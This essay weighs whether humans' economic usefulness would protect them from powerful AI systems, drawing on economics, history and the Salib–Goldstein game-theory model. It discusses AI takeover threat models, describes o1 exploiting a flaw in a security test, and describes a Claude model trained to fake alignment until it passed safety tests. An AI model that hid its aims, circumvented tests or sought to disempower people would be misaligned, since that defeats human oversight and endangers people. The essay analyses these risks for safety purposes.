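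For an AI system, the scarce resource is computing power, or compute. In Smith's main example, one unit of compute can provide $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, and a human doctor can provide $200 worth of care in an hour. If the AI sees the patient, society gets $1,000 plus the value of the doctor's other work, which is much less than $200. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, society gets $2,200, so the doctor keeps her job even though the AI is five times better at it.

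Comparative advantage leaves work for a human doctor when the AI has something more valuable to do. But as *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, we can't infer from comparative advantage how much people will earn or how many jobs there will be. If one fifth of a unit of compute provides as much care as an hour of the doctor's time, her pay depends on the price of compute.

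| Price of a unit of compute | Cost of $200 worth of AI care | Most the doctor can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $100 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $2 | $2 |
| $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.10 |

An AI that costs $2,000 a unit is too expensive to use as a doctor. If the price is 50 cents a unit, the AI can do an hour of a human doctor's work for ten cents, so nobody will pay her more than ten cents an hour. She still has a comparative advantage and can find work, but ten hours of it would earn her a dollar, which may not buy a day's food.

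Smith replies that compute will not become cheap in this sense. He argues that the more AI produces, the richer society becomes and the more it will pay for the best uses of AI, which keeps compute too expensive for less valuable uses. He thinks a very rich society might happily pay a human doctor $2,000 for an appointment. His argument depends on demand for compute growing faster than supply, which comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee.

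### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo worked out what happens if compute keeps growing without limit. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work, including physical work, given enough compute. He discloses that he serves on an economic advisory council for Anthropic.

For each kind of work, Restrepo writes

X = L + Q/α,

where X is the amount done, L is the human labour and Q the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. If an extra unit of compute adds A to the economy's output, a worker can earn at most A × α, because above that wage an employer would use a machine.

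He distinguishes between bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy and science are probably bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary. In the long run the economy automates all the bottlenecks, despite comparative advantage. If AI made engines and people made gearboxes, then as compute grew, factories would have more engines but no more gearboxes, so they could not build more cars. It would then be profitable to have AI make gearboxes too, and the gearbox makers could charge no more than it cost to have AI do their work.

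People might go on doing some supplementary work indefinitely. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, which is more cautious than Fortune's (2026) report that he argues most human work won't be. This work would not pay particularly well, because employers would leave it to people only if they did it for less than the cost of the compute.

Labour's share of all income falls towards zero. If H is the compute needed to replace everyone's work and Q is now all the compute in the economy, the share can be no larger than

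H / (Q + H).

Restrepo estimates the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second, so people supply more than 99.99 percent of the total. Computing capacity would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match them, and 8 million-fold to reduce the human share to 1 percent. At the average pace implied by Restrepo's figures since 2007, the 80,000-fold increase would take about 26 years. Computers could match human work much sooner, because few jobs use everything a brain can do and better software needs less compute for the same work.

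A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a decent income. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because people could always form a separate economy without AI and produce what they used to. His equations also suggest that wages would rise with technology if AI did science as well, although labour's share of the economy would still vanish. The doctor's ten cents might then buy a good deal if AI had also made everything she needed very cheap.

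The argument about total wages assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land and energy, the people in the separate economy have to compete for them with the owners of the machines. Restrepo thinks the harm would be limited, because AI would help increase the supply of both, and because people own the land and would collect the rent. That is reasonable where people own the AI and the courts protect property, but much less reassuring where an AI power could take the land.

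### Would an AI power rather have the land?

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI far more capable than people would probably kill them, accepts comparative advantage. In his example of two countries that make hot dogs and buns, trade saves the more productive country one of its 26 hours of work and the less productive one five of its 50. But the calculation assumes that both countries will continue to exist, and leaves out the possibility that one would gain more by taking the other's territory.

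Yudkowsky compares people with horses, which could still pull carts after the car arrived but no longer earned enough to pay for their hay. He also notes that Europeans did not always find Native Americans' labour more profitable than their land. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up less than one part in two billion of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77. Yudkowsky observes that Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. Someone also couldn't get $77 by selling him a cookie he wanted if he could buy the same cookie for less elsewhere. In the terms used for small states, the seller isn't indispensable, because the buyer has a substitute.

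An AI power could price people out of the land that feeds them without being hostile to them. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. By a rough calculation, solar panels covering that much land might generate 480 kilowatt-hours a day. If each kilowatt-hour earned one cent after the cost of the panels, the land would bring in $4.80 a day. Someone who earned ten cents an hour for ten hours a day could offer only $1 a day to keep growing food on it. The AI power would compete for cropland only if it wanted that much electricity and cheaper land, such as desert, had run out.

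Yudkowsky expects that a later AI system would want all the energy it could get, because companies make more money from systems that pursue their goals relentlessly. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the test system, restarted the program and made it print the answer. Persistence on one assigned problem is weak evidence that a later system would want unlimited energy.

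Smith also uses the example of horses, and agrees that AI could in principle bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He doubts this will happen, partly because chip factories become more expensive with each generation, so energy alone cannot produce unlimited compute. He also expects governments to limit AI's energy use if lives are at stake, and in a later repost he recommends laws to keep data centres from using too much land and energy. His argument depends on people owning the AI, and one of his worries is that it might come to own itself. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about who will be in control than about economics.

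### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect AI to ignore human offers of trade often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin connect this comparison with Restrepo's model, since even a vastly superior AI would have better uses for some of its time. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, argues that the comparison also gets wrong why people don't trade with ants. Ants could do a lot that people would pay for, such as cleaning pipes, guarding crops against other insects or carrying glue into small cracks, and people can't get most of this work by force.

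She estimates that a million ants eat 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, and that a colony might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. A human cleaner in the United States charges around $35 an hour. In her view, people can't make this trade because they can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them. AI systems can already talk to people, so that obstacle would not prevent trade between them.

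Honeybees complicate her explanation. People can't negotiate with bees either, but they still use bees' labour by controlling their surroundings. They keep bees in hives for honey and move the hives to fields for pollination. An AI power might likewise prefer to control people, even if it could talk to them.

Grace recognises a more serious difference: ants can do things people can't, while AI may eventually do everything people can. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, because an AI could become very powerful before it became better at every task. She also thinks even an unskilled creature can be useful if it understands a request to move out of the way. Such cooperation would be useful to an AI power as long as moving or killing people took effort.

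### Which needs might last?

AI research probably offers people the least lasting protection, because companies are trying hard to automate it and each success helps with the next. METR's findings suggest that people will still matter there for some time, but counting on decades would be risky. Physical work should protect people for longer, because repairs happen in cramped, unfamiliar places where a robot that fails can do real damage. But once robots can build and maintain other robots, their numbers could grow quickly, as BASF's ammonia production did after its first plant worked.

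Chip-making is the physical need most likely to last, since even TSMC cannot quickly bring a new generation of chips into production. An AI power could shorten its dependence by using older chips. It would need the engineers and technicians who know how to run the factories much more than it would need other people.

Only two needs have no obvious end. People may always want some things from other people, though this demand depends on what people can afford. Human labour will also be worth something as long as compute is scarce, but wages could be lower than the cost of living.

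Restrepo's model also suggests that demand for a skill may peak shortly before AI replaces it. While AI cannot do the last step of an essential process, people who can may earn a large premium because the process cannot be completed without them. If compute is plentiful when an AI system learns that step, their wages immediately fall to the cost of using AI instead.

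## Would being needed protect people from AI powers?

If AI powers can't do without human work for some years, people would have something to bargain with during that time, as Sweden did, but how well this protected them would depend on what they got in return. An AI power might keep people alive without leaving them free, or leave them free in daily life while making all the important decisions itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the loss of influence as a separate danger, because people could stay numerous and prosperous while losing any real say over where civilisation is heading. It counts the loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain that say.

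An AI power that needs people's work has a reason to keep them alive, but it has a reason to leave them free only if it cannot get the work with fewer resources by force.

### Can an AI power take human work by force?

Germany captured about 3.4 million Soviet soldiers in 1941, and around 2 million of them had died by February 1942, mostly of hunger, cold and disease. In the autumn of 1941, when the war in the east was lasting longer than planned and German industry was short of workers, Hitler ordered officials to use the prisoners as labour. The need for labour saved some lives, since the surviving prisoners got somewhat more food and died less quickly. But it did not free them, and more than a million more died before the war ended.

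Skilled work is harder to extract by force, as Brooks argued, but the Soviet Union managed it. Its secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and put him in charge of a design office inside a prison, where he and other prisoners developed the Tu-2 bomber. An AI power would probably find such coercion easier, since it could watch every step of an engineer's work. But if it understood the work well enough to judge each step, it might soon be able to do the work itself.

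Suppose human work is worth 100 a year to an AI power, which pays 60 for it and gains 40. Forced workers would produce only half as much, and feeding and guarding them would cost 30, so the AI power would gain only 20 and would do better to pay people. But if constant surveillance raised forced output to 75 and cut the cost of food and guards to 15, force would yield 60, and people could beat that only by working for less than 40. The cost of conquering them would let them ask for more, at least until the AI power had weapons that made conquest cheap.

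### How many people would it need?

People might also refuse to work, but a strike succeeds only if enough of them join it. If 10 million people can do a job and the AI power needs 1 million, more than 9 million have to refuse before it runs short. If 5,000 people know how to run the best chip factories and it needs 4,000 of them, only 1,001 have to refuse. Specialists can therefore bargain much better than labourers.

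The specialists would also be cheap to satisfy. Paying all 5,000 of them $10 million a year would cost $50 billion, which a power on the scale of a large state could easily afford. It would also have to keep their families safe, along with the people who feed, house and treat them. Even if each specialist required 100 other people, the total would be about half a million, or 0.006 percent of humanity.

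Everyone else would be protected only if the specialists demanded it as a condition of their work. Some might, because they would have friends and relatives outside the protected group. But the AI power could offer more to specialists who dropped this demand, or threaten the families in its care. The Dutch company had a few Bandanese teach newcomers to tend the nutmeg trees, but this did not protect the islanders it had no use for.

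If an AI power needed hundreds of millions of electricians, drivers and builders, that need would protect far more people, but it would be harder for them to use as leverage. They would have to organise across many countries, probably over networks that AI systems helped to run, and hold out longer than the power's stocks of spare parts.

### What if several AI powers need the same people?

After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted German rocket engineers and other specialists, partly to keep the other from getting them. About 1,600 eventually went to the United States on contracts. In October 1946, Soviet forces rounded up more than 2,000 in one operation and took them and their families to the Soviet Union. Both governments treated the specialists fairly well because they wanted their knowledge. Soviet engineers then learned what the Germans knew, and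 most of the Germans in the Soviet Union went home during the 1950s.

Competition between AI powers could help people who can move to either side or sell their work to it. A single AI power has to pay only slightly more than people could earn without it, while two have to outbid each other. A chip factory and its staff can't easily move, though, so either power might attack them.

Suppose two AI powers, A and B, each gain 40 a year from the same human-run factory, and each counts a loss to the other as an equal gain to itself. If A destroys the factory, it loses 40 and gains 40 from B's loss, so overall it is worse off by the cost of the attack. But if A has another source and gains only 10 a year from the shared factory, destroying it leaves A 30 better off before the cost of the attack.

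A might also seize the factory. If the factory is worth 30 a year to A after capture, seizing it yields 70 including B's loss, compared with 40 from trade. B can threaten to destroy the factory if A takes it. Because B would have lost the supply anyway, A has good reason to believe the threat, unless A could punish B severely for carrying it out.

| Outcome | When it is likely |
|---|---|
| Both leave the factory alone or guard it | Both need it about equally, and each can stop the other from profiting by an attack |
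| One seizes it | The attacker can run it with unwilling staff, and its rival can neither retake nor wreck it |
| One destroys it | The attacker has stocks or another source, and its rival does not |
| They divide the suppliers between them | Each can run its share, and both prefer that to fighting |

Two hostile powers can still divide a weaker party between them. Germany and the Soviet Union split Poland in 1939, less than two years before they went to war. Equal need may not last either, since each AI power would look for a substitute, and the first to find one would have a new reason to destroy the source its rival still depends on. People could make such an attack less likely by supplying both sides equally from several sites, so that neither would gain much by attacking one of them.

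### Do governments serve people because they need them?

People might lose some of their protection before any AI power exists, because their own governments might stop needing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on their work. Because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, even autocrats have had a reason to educate their subjects. If AI systems did this work, elections might continue while governments had less and less reason to respect the results.

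Governments also need people to carry out orders. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and declared a new German government. Civil servants refused to work for it, the central bank refused to give it money, and a general strike stopped much of the country. The rebels gave up within a week. If AI systems had run the ministries, the bank and the power stations, the officials and strikers would have had little to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with AI surveillance could predict unrest and stop it early.

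Taxing the profits of AI and paying everyone an income could make up for lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would make people depend on the government for their living just as the government stopped depending on them. They also doubt that the economy, the state and culture would keep one another in check, because a company that grows rich by replacing workers can use its money to influence laws and public opinion.

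This argument does not adequately explain why governments already support people whose work they do not need. Most rich countries, for example, spend a great deal of public money on pensioners. But pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so this support may itself depend on a system in which nearly everyone works at some point.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) critiques this account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that both assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. The assumption matters because people whose jobs are disappearing keep some leverage until the last essential work is automated, and they might use it to slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this difficult, since a country or company that kept people in charge could fall behind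 others that did not. They also admit that the effect of institutions' dependence on people is hard to recognise, because nobody has seen a society without that dependence.

### What rulers who live on oil suggest

Rentier states, which get most of their revenue from selling a resource instead of taxing their citizens' work, are the nearest thing to a test. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) predict that governments living on AI revenue will behave like the worst of these states. They would stop paying to educate people or keep them healthy because doing so would no longer bring in money. Drago and Laine suggest tracking the sources of government revenue to see whether this is happening. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

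Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and reported in 2001 that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income and religion. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that older differences between countries could explain such results. The Gulf monarchies, for instance, were autocracies before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic.

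Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the relationship had changed. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so rulers had less of it to spend on staying in power. After governments took over the industry, oil wealth did seem to help autocrats survive. This is a reasonable answer, though it narrows a general law to a claim about a few recent decades.

Oil seems more dangerous where rulers are already unaccountable. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before its discoveries. It now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

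Autocracies differ widely too. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in states like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, during a rebellion in the south. Although his government did not need most Omanis to produce its revenue, it had to keep them from joining the rebels.

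People can therefore gain some protection by being dangerous as well as by being useful. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last under an autocrat with AI surveillance and armed drones, who could spot a revolt early and suppress it without relying on soldiers. That seems right, if the AI systems kept obeying him. Rulers of oil states have always needed guards, officials and oil workers, so a government that had automated all three would have fewer reasons to be generous than any of those rulers.

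*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to urge governments to tax AI use soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It claims that most people in states such as Oman live in abject poverty, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the fall in child mortality. The tax could make a government more like a rentier state, since more of its income would come from AI. Taxing early makes sense if a country can build something lasting with the money, as Norway did, but a later government could repeal the tax or keep the revenue for itself.

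### Would rights for AI systems make peace pay?

Under current law, an AI system is property. Its owner can switch it off or retrain it, and has good reason to do so if the system pursues aims of its own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this gives a capable AI system strong reason to attack first. They model the problem as a game between people and AIs, with numbers for what each side gains.

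| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

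A treaty would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to punish a side that broke the treaty and won. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. AI systems could then trade with people, for example by exchanging a vaccine design for computing power. Courts can enforce small bargains like these. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, each side will have gained more than 5,000 after 1,667 bargains, and attacking is no longer worthwhile.

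This result depends on how much the two sides care about later bargains. If each bargain is worth just 0.1 percent less to them than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and the attack is still worth more. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more bargains, but that is true only if the discount stays below 0.06 percent per bargain. It might well be that low with thousands of exchanges a day, but not if one side expected trade to stop soon.

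The most likely reason to expect trade to end is that robots will replace human workers. Salib and Goldstein accept that their solution works only if neither side knows when the last bargain will come, and that it fails if human labour becomes worthless. An AI power that expected robots to replace people in ten years could trade peacefully until then and then attack. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack earlier, while they still could, and the AI power would have to consider that from the start.

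Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will postpone this, perhaps indefinitely. They make an exception for an AI limited by energy, because people need energy to live. Such an AI would gain by taking over power production and letting people starve. An AI limited by computing power would have more reason to hire people, since they don't need advanced chips to survive.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to trust the other. If trade is worth 6,000 to each, holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to attack. If trade is worth 20,000, holding back can be the better choice even when a side thinks an attack is 90 percent likely. More valuable trade makes peace easier to keep when trust is low. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights would also help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

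They cite Saumitra Jha's finding that Indian towns with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. Jha attributes this to medieval ports, where Muslim merchants offered connections across the Indian Ocean that their Hindu neighbours could neither copy nor seize. If he is right, his study supports trade as a protection only while the weaker side has something to offer that the stronger side can neither copy nor seize, and people may no longer have anything like that to offer AI powers.

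War is also destructive, which could protect people for longer than trade does. In another of their examples, each side has an even chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of everything. Each can expect to get 40 percent of what exists now, so both would prefer a peace that gave each of them half. But if the AI side had a 95 percent chance of winning, it could expect 76 percent from a war and people only 4 percent. Both would still be better off with a peace deal, but people might have to accept one that gave them little more than 4 percent.

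Salib and Goldstein suggest deterring war with a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs took over. This is a demolition threat, and in one way a better one than Taiwan could make, because people could live without those chips more easily than an AI power could. But the AI power might disable the system before attacking, or have stockpiled chips. It would also have a reason to strike before the system was ready.

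Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, which might lose a war against people and can still gain from trading with them. If an AI is strong enough to ignore people, they write, "We are dead either way." They also treat all AIs as a single side, so their model does not cover rival AIs that might fight over the same human supplier.

### Could people be safe without being needed?

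People own almost everything that AI systems would have to buy, and might live on rents and dividends even if nobody wanted their work. Guive Assadi defends this possibility in AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Unlike Salib and Goldstein's view, he says, his doesn't require AI systems to hire anyone. He argues that if AIs owned property too, they would hesitate to take people's property because doing so could disrupt the capital markets they relied on themselves. His essay *The case for AI property rights* adds that socialist governments have avoided ruin only by tolerating a good deal of secure property.

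A commenter on *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that very powerful AI could replace the system with one that did not recognise human property. AI might also be able to take human property without replacing the system. American settlers and governments took Native Americans' land while keeping their own property secure enough for investment to flourish. Markets can survive expropriation if everyone else is confident they won't be next. Assadi's argument is therefore stronger if the AI owners differ greatly in power, because the weaker ones would have reason to worry about the precedent.

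The comparison with small states is weakest on the question of aims, because people build and train AI systems, whereas Sweden could not decide what Hitler wanted. If developers succeed in making an AI system care about people, it will protect them whether or not it needs their work, much as parents look after a baby. Salib and Goldstein mention the more modest possibility that systems trained on human writing might come to prefer having people do certain tasks.

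People also start out in the stronger position. A small state's powerful neighbour is usually already armed, whereas developers can still switch off, retrain or refuse to release today's AI systems. They could use the years in which AI depends on human work to find and correct any dangerous aims it has.

An AI system with such aims would have a reason to hide them during those years. In one experiment that Salib and Goldstein describe, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to have an unwanted goal, and the model reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its safety tests. The experiment shows that good behaviour in a test can be a poor guide to later behaviour, just as a great power's good behaviour can be while it still needs a supplier. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces unwanted goals, because the researchers planted this one.
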